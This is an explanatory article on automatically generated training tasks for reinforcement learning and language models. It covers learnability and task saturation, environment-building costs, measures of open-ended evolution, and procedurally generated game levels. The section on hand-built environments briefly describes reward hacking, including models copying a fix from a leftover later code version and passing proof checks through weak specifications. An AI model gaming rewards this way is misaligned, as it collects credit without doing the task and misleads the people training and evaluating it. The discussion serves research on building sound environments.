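# Automatically generated training tasks: what open-endedness research shows

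## Why generate training tasks automatically?

In automatic task generation, a program, rather than a person, produces the problems on which a machine-learning system trains. The program may be a few lines of code that lay out random mazes, or a large language model that writes math questions for itself or another model. Since the 1990s, open-endedness researchers have tried to build systems that keep inventing new problems and learning to solve them. They began with simulated organisms, then moved on to game levels and virtual worlds, and more recently to language models.

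Much of the present interest has a practical cause. Learning systems use up their training problems, and good replacements are expensive.

### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent improves by trial and error. It acts in an environment, a program that takes each action and returns an observation and a numerical reward. A task is a goal set in an environment, with a rule that decides whether the agent met it. For example, a maze program is an environment, and reaching the exit within a hundred steps is a task. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. In the formal version in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from everything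 it has observed so far. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for somewhat less.

An agent can score highly on tasks it has seen many times in training without having learned anything general. Researchers therefore keep some tasks out of training and use them only to measure ability. Scores on these held-out tasks can be much lower than scores on the training tasks. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy approached 95% on the training problems but stayed below 60% on held-out ones.

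For a language model, acting means writing text, and the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the answer. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the simplest form, in which the verifier returns 1 if the finished text contains a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The method suits mathematics and programming well because a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that this means nobody has to read each response.

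Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm of this type. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose that a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and six of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.75, so each success has an advantage of +0.25 and each failure has one of −0.75. The update makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The task then contributes nothing to the update, although the model has used computation to produce eight answers.

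### How a fixed pool runs out

The pass rate p is the share of the learner's attempts at a task that succeed. In the example above, p is 0.75 and the average of the squared advantages is 0.1875, or 0.75 × 0.25. In general, this average equals p(1−p). Foster and colleagues use p(1−p) to measure learnability, meaning how much the current learner can still learn from a task. They also argue mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that the expected gain from one update cannot exceed an amount proportional to p(1−p).

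Learnability peaks at 0.25, for a task with a pass rate of 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.95 it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the peak, and at 1 it is zero. Sampling makes this worse, because a learner with a pass rate of 0.95 gets all eight attempts right about two times in three, and those attempts then provide no signal.

In its original form, however, GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Foster and colleagues find that this division removes p(1−p) from their bound, but Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, hold that the size of the update still scales with the square root of p(1−p). Either way, the signal vanishes when every attempt gets the same result. Also, p(1−p) measures only how inconsistent the learner is. Foster and colleagues note that a question about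 the result of a coin flip would score 0.25 forever, even though there would be nothing to learn from it.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, the learner at first always fails 300, solves another 400 in 50% of attempts and solves the other 300 in 95% of attempts. As it trains, tasks move to the right in the table below. Some of the tasks it always failed become solvable because skills learned on other tasks carry over.

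| Stage | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 | p = 1 | Average pass rate | Total p(1−p) | Tasks with mixed results in 8 attempts (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 400 | 300 | 0 | 48.5% | 114.25 | 498 |
| Early | 200 | 100 | 400 | 300 | 73% | 44 | 234 |
| Late | 150 | 50 | 100 | 700 | 82% | 17.25 | 83 |
| End | 150 | 0 | 0 | 850 | 85% | 0 | 0 |

By the late stage, the pool still holds 1,000 tasks and takes 8,000 attempts per pass, but its learnability has fallen by 85%. At the end, the learner never succeeds on the last 150 tasks, so they give no training signal, and the other tasks in the pool can't help it learn to solve them.

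Attempts with zero advantage also dilute the useful ones, because the algorithm averages the update over the whole batch. If they make up half the batch, the update shrinks by half. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that they made up about 40% in one set-up. To avoid this waste, Foster and colleagues sampled more questions than they needed at each step and trained only on the most learnable, which improved final scores on held-out questions. But on GSM8K, learnable questions became scarce as training went on, and they had to double the number of candidates to find enough.

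The invented pool has a close real counterpart. Kim and colleagues had a small reasoning model attempt each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times, so more than 60% of the pool was nearly useless for ordinary training. Further training on the full set raised the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.9%. They then trained the same starting model on 2,147 new questions from a harder collection, chosen because the model solved them about half the time, and the average reached 44.0%. The model still had room to improve, but the original set had too few suitable questions.

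Solved tasks still have some training value. Kim and colleagues collected the model's rare wrong answers to nearly solved questions and made it continue from partway through the error, at a point where it recovered about half the time. Training on these starting points brought the average to 44.5%, slightly higher than training on the new questions did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, asked the model to write wrong solutions on purpose and put two of them in each group of eight. With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 41.2 over eight benchmarks, compared with 38.7 with plain GRPO and 35.8 before training. Even plain GRPO therefore gained something from questions that the model had answered correctly eight times out of eight. One likely reason is that the model could still fail some of these questions, since a question with a true pass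 rate of 0.9 has a 43% chance of being answered correctly all eight times.

A similar approach is possible for tasks that the learner never solves, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the dead zone. The paper describes making a substantial fraction of them learnable by supplying the opening part of a solution.

All of these methods get more training out of a pool of tasks, so a pool can still be useful after plain GRPO stalls on it. How much more they can get is unclear. Kim and colleagues saw performance level off under the first set of wrong answers and rise again after they collected a second set from the updated model, but two rounds are too few to tell how long that can go on.

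### What a hand-built environment takes

The obvious remedy is to write new tasks. Barber and Denain's FAQ for the research organisation Epoch AI draws on interviews and correspondence with 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that supply them with environments. One of its examples is a copy of a holiday-rental website. An engineer has to build the site, with realistic listings, prices and working filters. Someone then has to write a goal, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and a verifier that checks the answer.

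The builder then has to protect the task against cheating, which the interviewees consistently named as the most important mark of quality. In this kind of cheating, usually called reward hacking, the learner collects the reward without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to repair software may find the repair in a later version of the code that the builder forgot to remove. Even formal proof, which looks like the strictest verifier available, leaves gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model had to write programs that a proof checker would accept, but a program could pass because the specification was too weak or because a helper function gave away the answer. Filters caught the obvious tricks but could not reliably catch these.

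Builders must also make tasks the right difficulty. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a task that no attempt solves may be impossible. A developer might also drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, so training can make a task obsolete even if it took days of expert work to build.

The interviewees mostly said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple website replica costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Refilling the hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, not counting the worlds the tasks take place in. Suppliers also said their main bottleneck was quality control as the number of task writers grew. Li and colleagues add that hand-built simulations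 cover a limited range of situations. A program that produced sound tasks at the right difficulty, for only the cost of running it, would remove most of these constraints.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that cheap tasks don't really save money. They assume 64 attempts per task, each 500,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), at $15 per million tokens. Computation then costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if developers use the task in five runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if the cheaper task is less informative, and in their view procedurally generated tasks are less varied and give weaker signals. The three write for Mechanize, a company that builds environments, and the length of the attempts was their own projection a year ahead, so the exact figure deserves some caution. To the extent that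 computation makes up most of the cost, they seem right that a generated task has to teach about as much per attempt as the hand-made one it replaces.

### Three meanings of "unlimited tasks"

Claims about an endless supply of tasks can refer to quite different things. An experiment in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) helps separate them because it varied some while holding others fixed.

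Unlimited instances are the easiest to get. One environment in the experiment gives the model a random list of numbers to sort and checks the result with an ordinary sorting program. It can generate endless lists, and longer ones are harder to sort. But a model can stop learning even with an endless supply of problems. When Zeng and colleagues kept the difficulty within a low, fixed range, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero, just as in a finite pool. They avoided this by raising the difficulty each time the model's success rate reached 90%.

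An environment that generates lists to sort can produce unlimited problems, but they are all of one kind. Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 50 environments that none had trained on. All four models did better with larger collections. Since a single environment can already generate any number of problems, the improvement came from variety rather than volume. The researchers built all 400 environments in their full suite by hand, after early trials in which leading language models of the time struggled to do so unaided. People still had to intervene to keep the instructions unambiguous, the problems valid and varied, and the verifiers robust.

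If the learner's ability grew without limit, its scores on held-out tasks would keep rising for as long as training continued. The experiment started from a small model whose progress had stalled after more than 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 hours on those problems raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 hours on the 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points. New kinds of problem can evidently restart a stalled learner's progress, but a gain over 1,100 hours doesn't show that the progress would last, and the number of kinds is fixed at 400, however many instances each one generates.

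A model's improvement can also stall before the tasks run out. Foster and colleagues found many questions that a heavily trained model still answered inconsistently, but training on them barely improved it. The researchers could not tell whether the model lacked capacity, had begun to overfit, or was forgetting old answers as it learned new ones.

A short program can generate unlimited instances of a task. Since the 1990s, the builders of these systems have wanted learners whose abilities keep growing without limit. It is easy to confuse the two when a generator never repeats itself. The main question for research on these systems, from simulated organisms to language models that write their own exercises, is whether an unlimited supply of instances has ever produced unlimited growth in what the learner can do.

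## What would count as open-ended growth?

To judge whether a system's growth is unlimited, researchers need a test that separates real growth from endless variation on one theme. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus on how to define open-ended evolution. One recent definition, from machine learning, is based on what an observer can predict. Researchers in artificial life, who simulate evolution in software, have mostly counted the innovations that survive.

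### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the machine-learning definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as mazes, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer builds a statistical model from the first t artifacts and uses it to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E denotes the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The observer must choose the loss without any knowledge of the system.

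The system is novel if a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead, however much the observer has already seen:

For all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

For all T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold. Learnability here is a property of a whole sequence, not of a single task as in Foster and colleagues' p(1−p).

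A television showing random static fails the test. The observer gradually learns how the static is distributed, and then there is nothing left to learn. Strictly, the static doesn't meet the formula for novelty even at the first frame, because a given model has the same expected loss on every future frame. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but the sequence isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

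The same argument applies to a program that draws every maze from one fixed set of rules. It may never repeat a layout, but no future maze is less predictable, on average, than any other. The answer is less clear for a program that makes each maze larger than the last. The novelty condition can hold if the loss adds up the errors over the whole maze, because the loss can then grow with the maze. If the loss is the average error per cell, a larger maze may not be any more novel. The definition lets the observer choose the loss, since that choice determines which features are worth learning.

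A research field can count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues imagine a student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones less surprising. This works only as long as the student remembers enough of the earlier material. A student who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, and at that point having read more papers no longer helps.

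For this reason the definition allows for a time horizon. A finitely open-ended system meets both conditions up to some horizon, and an infinitely open-ended one meets them at any horizon. With a human observer, Hughes and colleagues count three artificial systems as open-ended, all with limits:

- AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. It did so only within a game whose rules people had invented.
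- POET evolves simulated terrains together with the agents that cross them. It will level off once the agents can solve every terrain that its encoding can describe.
- AdA, an agent trained on tasks in a simulated 3D world, had a horizon of about one month of training.

Language models trained on a fixed dataset fail to be open-ended for the same reason as the television. They can look open-ended to a person, because a person's memory is small compared with the range of the data, but not to an observer who has modelled the data. Hughes and colleagues think retraining on new data or checking a model's output against an external measure of validity could change this.

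The definition describes what an observer sees, which leaves a gap that matters for training. A learner can keep surprising its observers and still be weak in places. For example, amateurs can learn simple strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

### Counting what survives

Artificial-life researchers wanted a measure they could apply to both fossils and software. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed one in the 1990s, called evolutionary activity statistics. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used it to sort evolving systems into classes.

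The researcher first decides what to count as a component, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists. The idea is that useful innovations last. Three statistics follow from the counters:

- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by diversity. If three genotypes have existed for 5, 3 and 1 steps, diversity is 3, total activity is 9 and mean activity is 3.
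- New activity counts only components whose counters lie in a narrow band, high enough to suggest that they are useful but low enough that they are still recent. It is the sum of those counters divided by diversity.

Some components last through luck. To correct for this, the researcher runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the simulation that has the same mutation rate and the same number and timing of births and deaths, but picks at random which individuals reproduce and die. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

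| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | All neutral shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | Animal and plant families in the fossil record |

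Echo is a simulation by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, interaction rate and resource tax across their whole workable range and never saw class 3. They suspected that no artificial system of the time had reached it.

Their formal definition of "unbounded" requires that the highest value of a statistic, divided by the elapsed time, not approach zero as time goes to infinity. The square root of time therefore counts as bounded, even though it grows forever. No experiment can observe the limit, so researchers have to judge it from a finite graph.

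### Tierra, Geb and a disputed pass

Tierra, which Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, is a population of small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Nobody sets them tasks, and they can exploit one another. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Bedau applied his statistics to Tierra and Echo, and neither reached the unbounded class. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms in a run set up to favor neither short nor long ones, and found that they grew longer but no more complex.

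Geb, the system described in Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, did pass the test. Its world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares with room for at most 400 agents. Each agent's genome holds rules for growing a neural network of up to 20 neurons, which reads signals from nearby agents and can make the agent mate, kill, turn or move forward. Channon wrote no score for the agents to maximise, so whether an agent's genes spread depends entirely on what it and the other agents do.

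Channon counted as components the parts of the network-growing rules that agents actually used. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. The caps on agents and neurons kept diversity bounded, but new activity remained positive and mean activity kept climbing. Bedau and colleagues had allowed for this combination in a footnote, and Channon classed it as a second form of unbounded activity. That made Geb the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test.

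Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow drifts away from the real population over time, which makes it a poor comparison. And when diversity is bounded, a single component that survives forever is enough to make mean activity grow without limit. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps and checked the median as well as the mean. Geb passed again in the typical run, but five of the twenty runs effectively died out or stagnated, which Channon attributed to the small population.

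In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues object to the median because it keeps rising if selection preserves just over half of the components unchanged, even though nothing interesting is happening to them. More generally, they argue that it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the top class without being what anyone means by open-ended.

Geb's growth is also hard to describe. The first dominant agents turned in circles while trying to kill and mate, and then "rebels" evolved, which turned to face them. Later agents were different, but Channon could not work out what they were doing, which he calls a significant weakness of the system. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a human observer would have no good grounds for calling Geb learnable. Geb passed a test of survival, which is weaker evidence of growing ability than the word "unbounded" implies.

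Researchers still use the statistics. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) counted genes as components in a simulation called ToLSim and found that its total activity could grow without bound. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that the test has another limitation. Someone has to choose the components beforehand, so the statistics may miss the arrival of an entirely new kind of component. In *Editorial Introduction*, Channon et al. (2024) treat an ongoing series of major transitions, such as the emergence of many-celled organisms from single cells, as a separate type of open-ended evolution.

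### MODES and Avida

Dolson and colleagues proposed several measures in place of a single verdict, because they see open-endedness as a matter of degree. They first remove short-lived mutants by keeping only components that still have descendants a set number of generations later. They then calculate four quantities:

- Change is the number of surviving components that were absent from the previous sample.
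- Novelty is the number that have never appeared in any earlier sample.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any surviving genome. A site is informative if disabling it makes the organism less fit.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the surviving components, −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the share of component c. It rises when there are more components and when their shares are more equal.

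They tried the measures on two systems. In the simpler one, each organism was a string of 20 bits. In most set-ups, complexity rose to 20 and stopped, because the encoding fixed that limit in advance. With 100 bits, it could rise to 100.

The other system was Avida, a population of self-copying programs in which experimenters can reward particular computations with extra processor time. Without such rewards, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, probably because shorter code copies faster. With rewards for a fixed set of simple logic functions, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs, but novelty gradually declined.

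These results support an older criticism in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, that Avida's evolution stagnates without tasks supplied from outside. People chose the logic functions, and complexity kept growing only where those functions earned a reward. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) observes more generally that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

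### Evolution and culture as precedents

Life on Earth is the usual evidence that open-ended growth is possible. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes nature's inventiveness as the feature that most strongly distinguishes living things from non-living ones. In two fossil datasets that Bedau and colleagues used, one covering 7,111 families and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, diversity kept rising despite mass extinctions. Organisms make up much of each other's environment, so no engineer had to supply the tasks.

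The fossil evidence is weaker than its place in class 3 suggests. More recent rocks have left more fossils to study, which exaggerates the rise, and Bedau and colleagues list this bias among the problems still to resolve. They also had no neutral shadow for the biosphere and assumed that any family that left fossils had been well adapted. The number of families measures variety rather than ability. The record covers more than 500 million years of a single planet, so it can't establish a limit at infinity or show how often such growth occurs.

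Laboratory evolution avoids some of these problems. Dolson and colleagues cite an experiment in which twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations. A power law, which has no upper limit, best describes their fitness over time. This makes it more plausible that improvement can continue for a very long time, but it gives little evidence about whether an artificial system could do the same with a practical amount of computation.

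Human culture is the other common precedent, and it is closer to what builders of learning systems want because knowledge accumulates and people use it to solve new problems. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) considers the activity statistics the best available test of open-endedness in culture, but notes that they don't distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that only recombine existing parts. A culture could therefore score well without accumulating much knowledge.

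Culture also has advantages that a closed program lacks. Hughes and colleagues attribute scientific progress to testing hypotheses against a source of evidence, and that evidence comes from outside the scientists' heads. Channon excludes the global economy and internet traffic from his comparison of artificial systems because people keep intervening in them. Culture shows that people in contact with the world can keep finding new problems, but it is much weaker evidence that a program could do so on its own.

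### Four questions for any system

The disputes over these cases suggest what to ask of a system that generates its own tasks:

1. Did new learnable tasks keep arriving?
2. Did ability on held-out tasks keep rising?
3. Did growth stop, or did the experimenters stop the run?
4. Which parts did people supply?

New tasks have to be learnable, because random noise can also supply endless novelty. POET's developers later kept a running count, called ANNECS, of new environments that their agents went on to solve. But solving more new tasks doesn't guarantee progress on held-out ones, so held-out performance has to be tested separately. The activity statistics and MODES don't test it, because they track what survives within a population, where an agent may only be getting better at beating its current neighbours.

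The human contribution matters because it often limits how far a system can grow. People wrote the rules of Go, Avida's logic functions and the encoding of POET's terrains. If growth resumes only when someone extends one of these, the progress comes partly from that person.

Whether growth stopped by itself is the hardest question to settle. Suppose one learner can solve 300t/(t + 20) kinds of held-out task after t days of training, and another can solve 150 ln(1 + t/10). After five days they solve about 60 and 61 kinds, and after ten days 100 and 104. Ordinary variation between runs could hide a difference of that size. Yet the first learner will never reach 300, while the second will keep improving without limit. After 1,000 days they would solve 294 and 692. An experimenter who stopped both runs on day ten could not tell from the results which learner had a limit.

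A run that ends while still rising therefore shows only the minimum time growth can last. It isn't evidence that growth would have continued forever or that a plateau was close. A flat curve is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a limit of the tasks, the learner or the training method. When Zeng and colleagues moved their stalled model to 400 new environments, it began improving again.

Dolson and colleagues warn against judging a plateau by eye. They recommend finding the curve that best fits the data, then checking whether that curve has a limit. This helps only when the run is long enough to tell the candidate curves apart. Another approach is to raise a suspected ceiling and see whether growth follows. Channon did this in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019) by varying the size of Geb's world and the cap on neurons. He concluded that the complexity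 of the most complex agent could keep increasing as the system grew, but questioned whether growth at that rate could feasibly produce complex results.

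## Is an endless supply of game levels enough?

Procedural content generation means using a program, rather than a designer, to make game content such as levels, weapons or planets. The program takes a seed, which is a number that fixes all its random choices, and some parameters, such as the size of the map or the number of enemies. The same seed always gives the same level, and a new seed nearly always gives a different level.

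A constructive generator builds each level in a fixed series of steps that should leave it playable. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues wrote one for a simple version of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must find a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. Their generator lays out a maze, removes some walls at random and puts the player on an empty tile. It then places the key, the door and the enemies far from the player.

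A search-based generator makes many candidate levels, scores them and keeps altering the best ones. For *Zelda*, the score might be the length of the shortest route to the key and then the door. In ProcJam's *Seeds*, a 2016 magazine by procedural generation enthusiasts, Tommy Thompson describes using a search method of this kind, genetic algorithms, for his endless running game *Sure Footing*. Search can find levels that random placement would rarely produce, but both methods can only arrange pieces that a programmer has provided.

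### How many levels does an agent need?

Researchers in the 2010s commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, which hid how little the agents had learned. One of Justesen and colleagues' agents, trained on a single human-designed *Zelda* level, scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On other levels it did about as well as an agent pressing buttons at random, and often worse.

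Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels it takes to prevent this. In their game CoinRun, a character starts on the far left and must reach a coin on the far right without touching obstacles. They gave each agent a different number of training levels but the same amount of training, then tested it on levels it had never seen. They did the same with randomly generated mazes.

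| Training levels | New CoinRun levels solved | New mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.6% | not tested |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 95.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 97.8% | 87.5% |
| 128,000 | not tested | 99.1% |
| Unlimited | 98.3% | 99.4% |

The agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels solved 99.4% of them but only two-thirds of new levels, so it had memorised much of what it did. Most of the benefit of adding levels came by 4,000. The agent with an unlimited supply saw about two million levels, more than a hundred times as many as the agent with 16,000, and solved half a percentage point more. In the mazes, the benefit flattened out at around 128,000 levels.

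In both games, performance on held-out levels stopped improving because the agents made almost no mistakes. CoinRun has about four billion seeds, so the agents had not run out of levels. The rules and obstacles, which people had designed, set the ceiling on performance, and Cobbe and colleagues had kept CoinRun simple on purpose. They also made a harder version with several coins and moving monsters. Agents with unlimited levels of this version kept improving for about six billion time steps, but they also levelled off close to the best possible play.

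The learner can also limit performance. A smaller neural network trained on the same unlimited supply of CoinRun levels solved only 90.0% of new ones.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents that always met the levels in the same order seemed to make good progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game. These results show that variety matters. But in all these experiments the held-out levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so a high score is evidence that an agent has mastered one game, and only weak evidence of how it would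 do at any other.

### Many layouts, one skill

The number of levels is a poor guide to how much an agent can learn from them. For example, a grid of ten by ten cells allows about 5.7 × 10⁴² mazes in which exactly one route connects any two cells. A program that generated a million a second would need more than 10²⁹ years to produce them all. Yet an agent can solve every one with a single rule, which is to keep following the wall on its right. The rule takes the agent through each of the 99 passages at most twice, so it reaches the exit in fewer than 198 moves. An agent that has learned this rule could still learn to take shorter routes, but it has little else to learn from the remaining mazes.

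Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, make a related point with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Let |G| be the length of a generator's code in bits, N the number of different things it can produce, and K* the complexity of the most complex of them. They prove that

log₂ N ≤ K* ≤ |G| + log₂ N.

For the mazes, log₂ N is about 142, so the generator's code plus 142 bits, roughly the information in 18 characters of text, is enough to specify any maze in the set. Doubling the number of mazes adds only one bit. Rabii and Cook use the code's length as a proxy for the knowledge its designer put in, and they note that a huge set of possible outputs can still be bland. Their measure is limited because random static also has high complexity.

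Game designers know the problem from experience. Kate Compton, who worked on the game *Spore*, calls it the problem of ten thousand bowls of oatmeal. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (Short, 2016) quotes a reader's explanation that every bowl is unique because each oat lies in a different position, but that it is very hard to make those differences matter to anyone. According to *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* (Cross, 2017), Compton advised designers to make a smaller number of distinct things instead of an enormous number that most players can't tell apart.

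Short thinks generated variety holds players' interest when it affects how the game works, and that they soon learn to ignore decoration. The equivalent for a learning agent would be variation that changes which actions succeed. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can benefit from repetition that would bore a person. The maze agents needed about 128,000 layouts to properly learn what is arguably a single skill, though even that many couldn't teach them a second one.

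### What a difficulty setting can teach

A generator can also make its levels harder as the learner improves. Justesen and colleagues gave each of four arcade games a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Higher settings add enemies or things to collect, make the layout more complicated and, in some games, enlarge the playable area. Training starts at 0, and the setting rises by 0.01 after each win and falls by 0.01 after each loss. It therefore tends to settle where the agent wins half its games, which is also where p(1−p) peaks. (Later methods select levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own.)

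In *Frogs*, where the player has to cross roads and rivers, an agent that trained only at the highest difficulty never won at that difficulty, presumably because it almost never reached the goal by chance. The agent that began with easy levels won 57% of new levels at the highest difficulty.

But that agent failed all five of the game's human-designed levels. One of them has a river on the starting row. The generator never puts one there, even though it can make around 10²⁴ different levels at high difficulty. The other four look more like generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agent failed those too.

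The results were worse in *Boulderdash*, where the player has to collect gems while avoiding enemies and falling boulders. The agent died so often once these hazards appeared that the difficulty setting never rose above 0.2. An agent trained at full difficulty from the start scored 8.3 on the hardest levels, compared with 4.9 for this one. Under this rule, a setting that stops rising suggests that wins and losses roughly balance, so the agent probably had plenty of levels with mixed results. It still stopped improving, so well-chosen difficulty isn't enough by itself.

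Researchers have since used the same design to train language models. A seed and some parameters produce an algebra problem or a logic puzzle, and a verifier checks the answer. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) offer more than 100 such generators in *REASONING GYM* and describe the supply of training data as "virtually infinite". In RLVE, Zeng and colleagues adjust the difficulty of each of their 400 environments separately, so a model can work on hard sorting problems and easy geometry at the same time. *TRON* (2026) does this for visual reasoning, with 520 environments that draw images. *Reasoning Core* (2026) also uses a broad collection of generated problems, but trains models on written solutions instead of rewards.

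Raising the difficulty can take a model to problems that it would never have solved at the start, as it did in *Frogs*. It can also require a better method. A model might sort five numbers in a single step, but sorting 200 takes a procedure and careful record-keeping. However, sorting longer lists won't teach a model geometry, and beyond some length the task may mostly test how long the model can go without a mistake. The programmer decides in advance what "harder" means, and raising the difficulty setting can only make tasks harder in that way.

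### Could one generator be rich enough?

CoinRun is easy to criticize this way, but a much richer fixed generator might hold more than any learner could exhaust. Rabii and Cook's result doesn't rule this out, because it limits the length of the description a task needs, not the difficulty of solving it. A few lines of code can generate the problem of factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, which no known method could solve in practice on today's computers. But a learner that always fails gets no training signal, so a useful generator would need tasks at every stage between easy and impossible, with the earlier ones preparing the learner for the later ones.

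The most plausible way to get levels that demand new strategies from a fixed set of parts is to have the parts interact. Short gives the example of the card game *Dominion*, where the Peddler card may be pointless alongside some cards and a huge source of points alongside others. New combinations of existing cards can therefore demand new strategies. This kind of variety is much more useful than the variety that comes from rearranging a maze.

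NetHack and Craftax are natural test cases. NetHack is a dungeon game that volunteers have been extending since the 1980s, and Craftax is a research environment that combines similar dungeons with mining and crafting. Both generate a new world for every game, and their monsters, tools and spells affect one another in many ways. In a public NetHack competition in 2021, no entrant's program won the game, so programs were then still far from mastering it. That result is too old to show how well the strongest agents of 2026 would do.

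Even a low score today would only partly support the reply. It would show that the game still held unsolved problems, but an agent might be stuck on them, as the *Boulderdash* agent was. Training one agent for a very long time and tracking its progress both in the game and on other tasks would give more convincing evidence. If the agent kept improving at NetHack and at nothing else, the generator would be enough for training an expert NetHack player but not for developing general ability.

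### Games written by a language model

Researchers can also generate the games themselves. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write complete JavaScript games from short descriptions. A script then checks that each game runs, produces proper observations and behaves identically when the same actions are repeated. The script can't check whether the game matches the description, so people also play it and ask the model in ordinary language for corrections.

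The model produced copies of 24 existing games, including CoinRun and the other Procgen titles, and several variants. Some variants require more of an agent than others. In a new version of *Flappy Bird*, the player has to drop through a hoop instead of flying between obstacles. The controls are the same, but the old strategy no longer works. A version of *Frostbite* moves the action from the Arctic to a jungle but keeps the same rules. It may test whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar images, but otherwise it isn't meaningfully different from the original.

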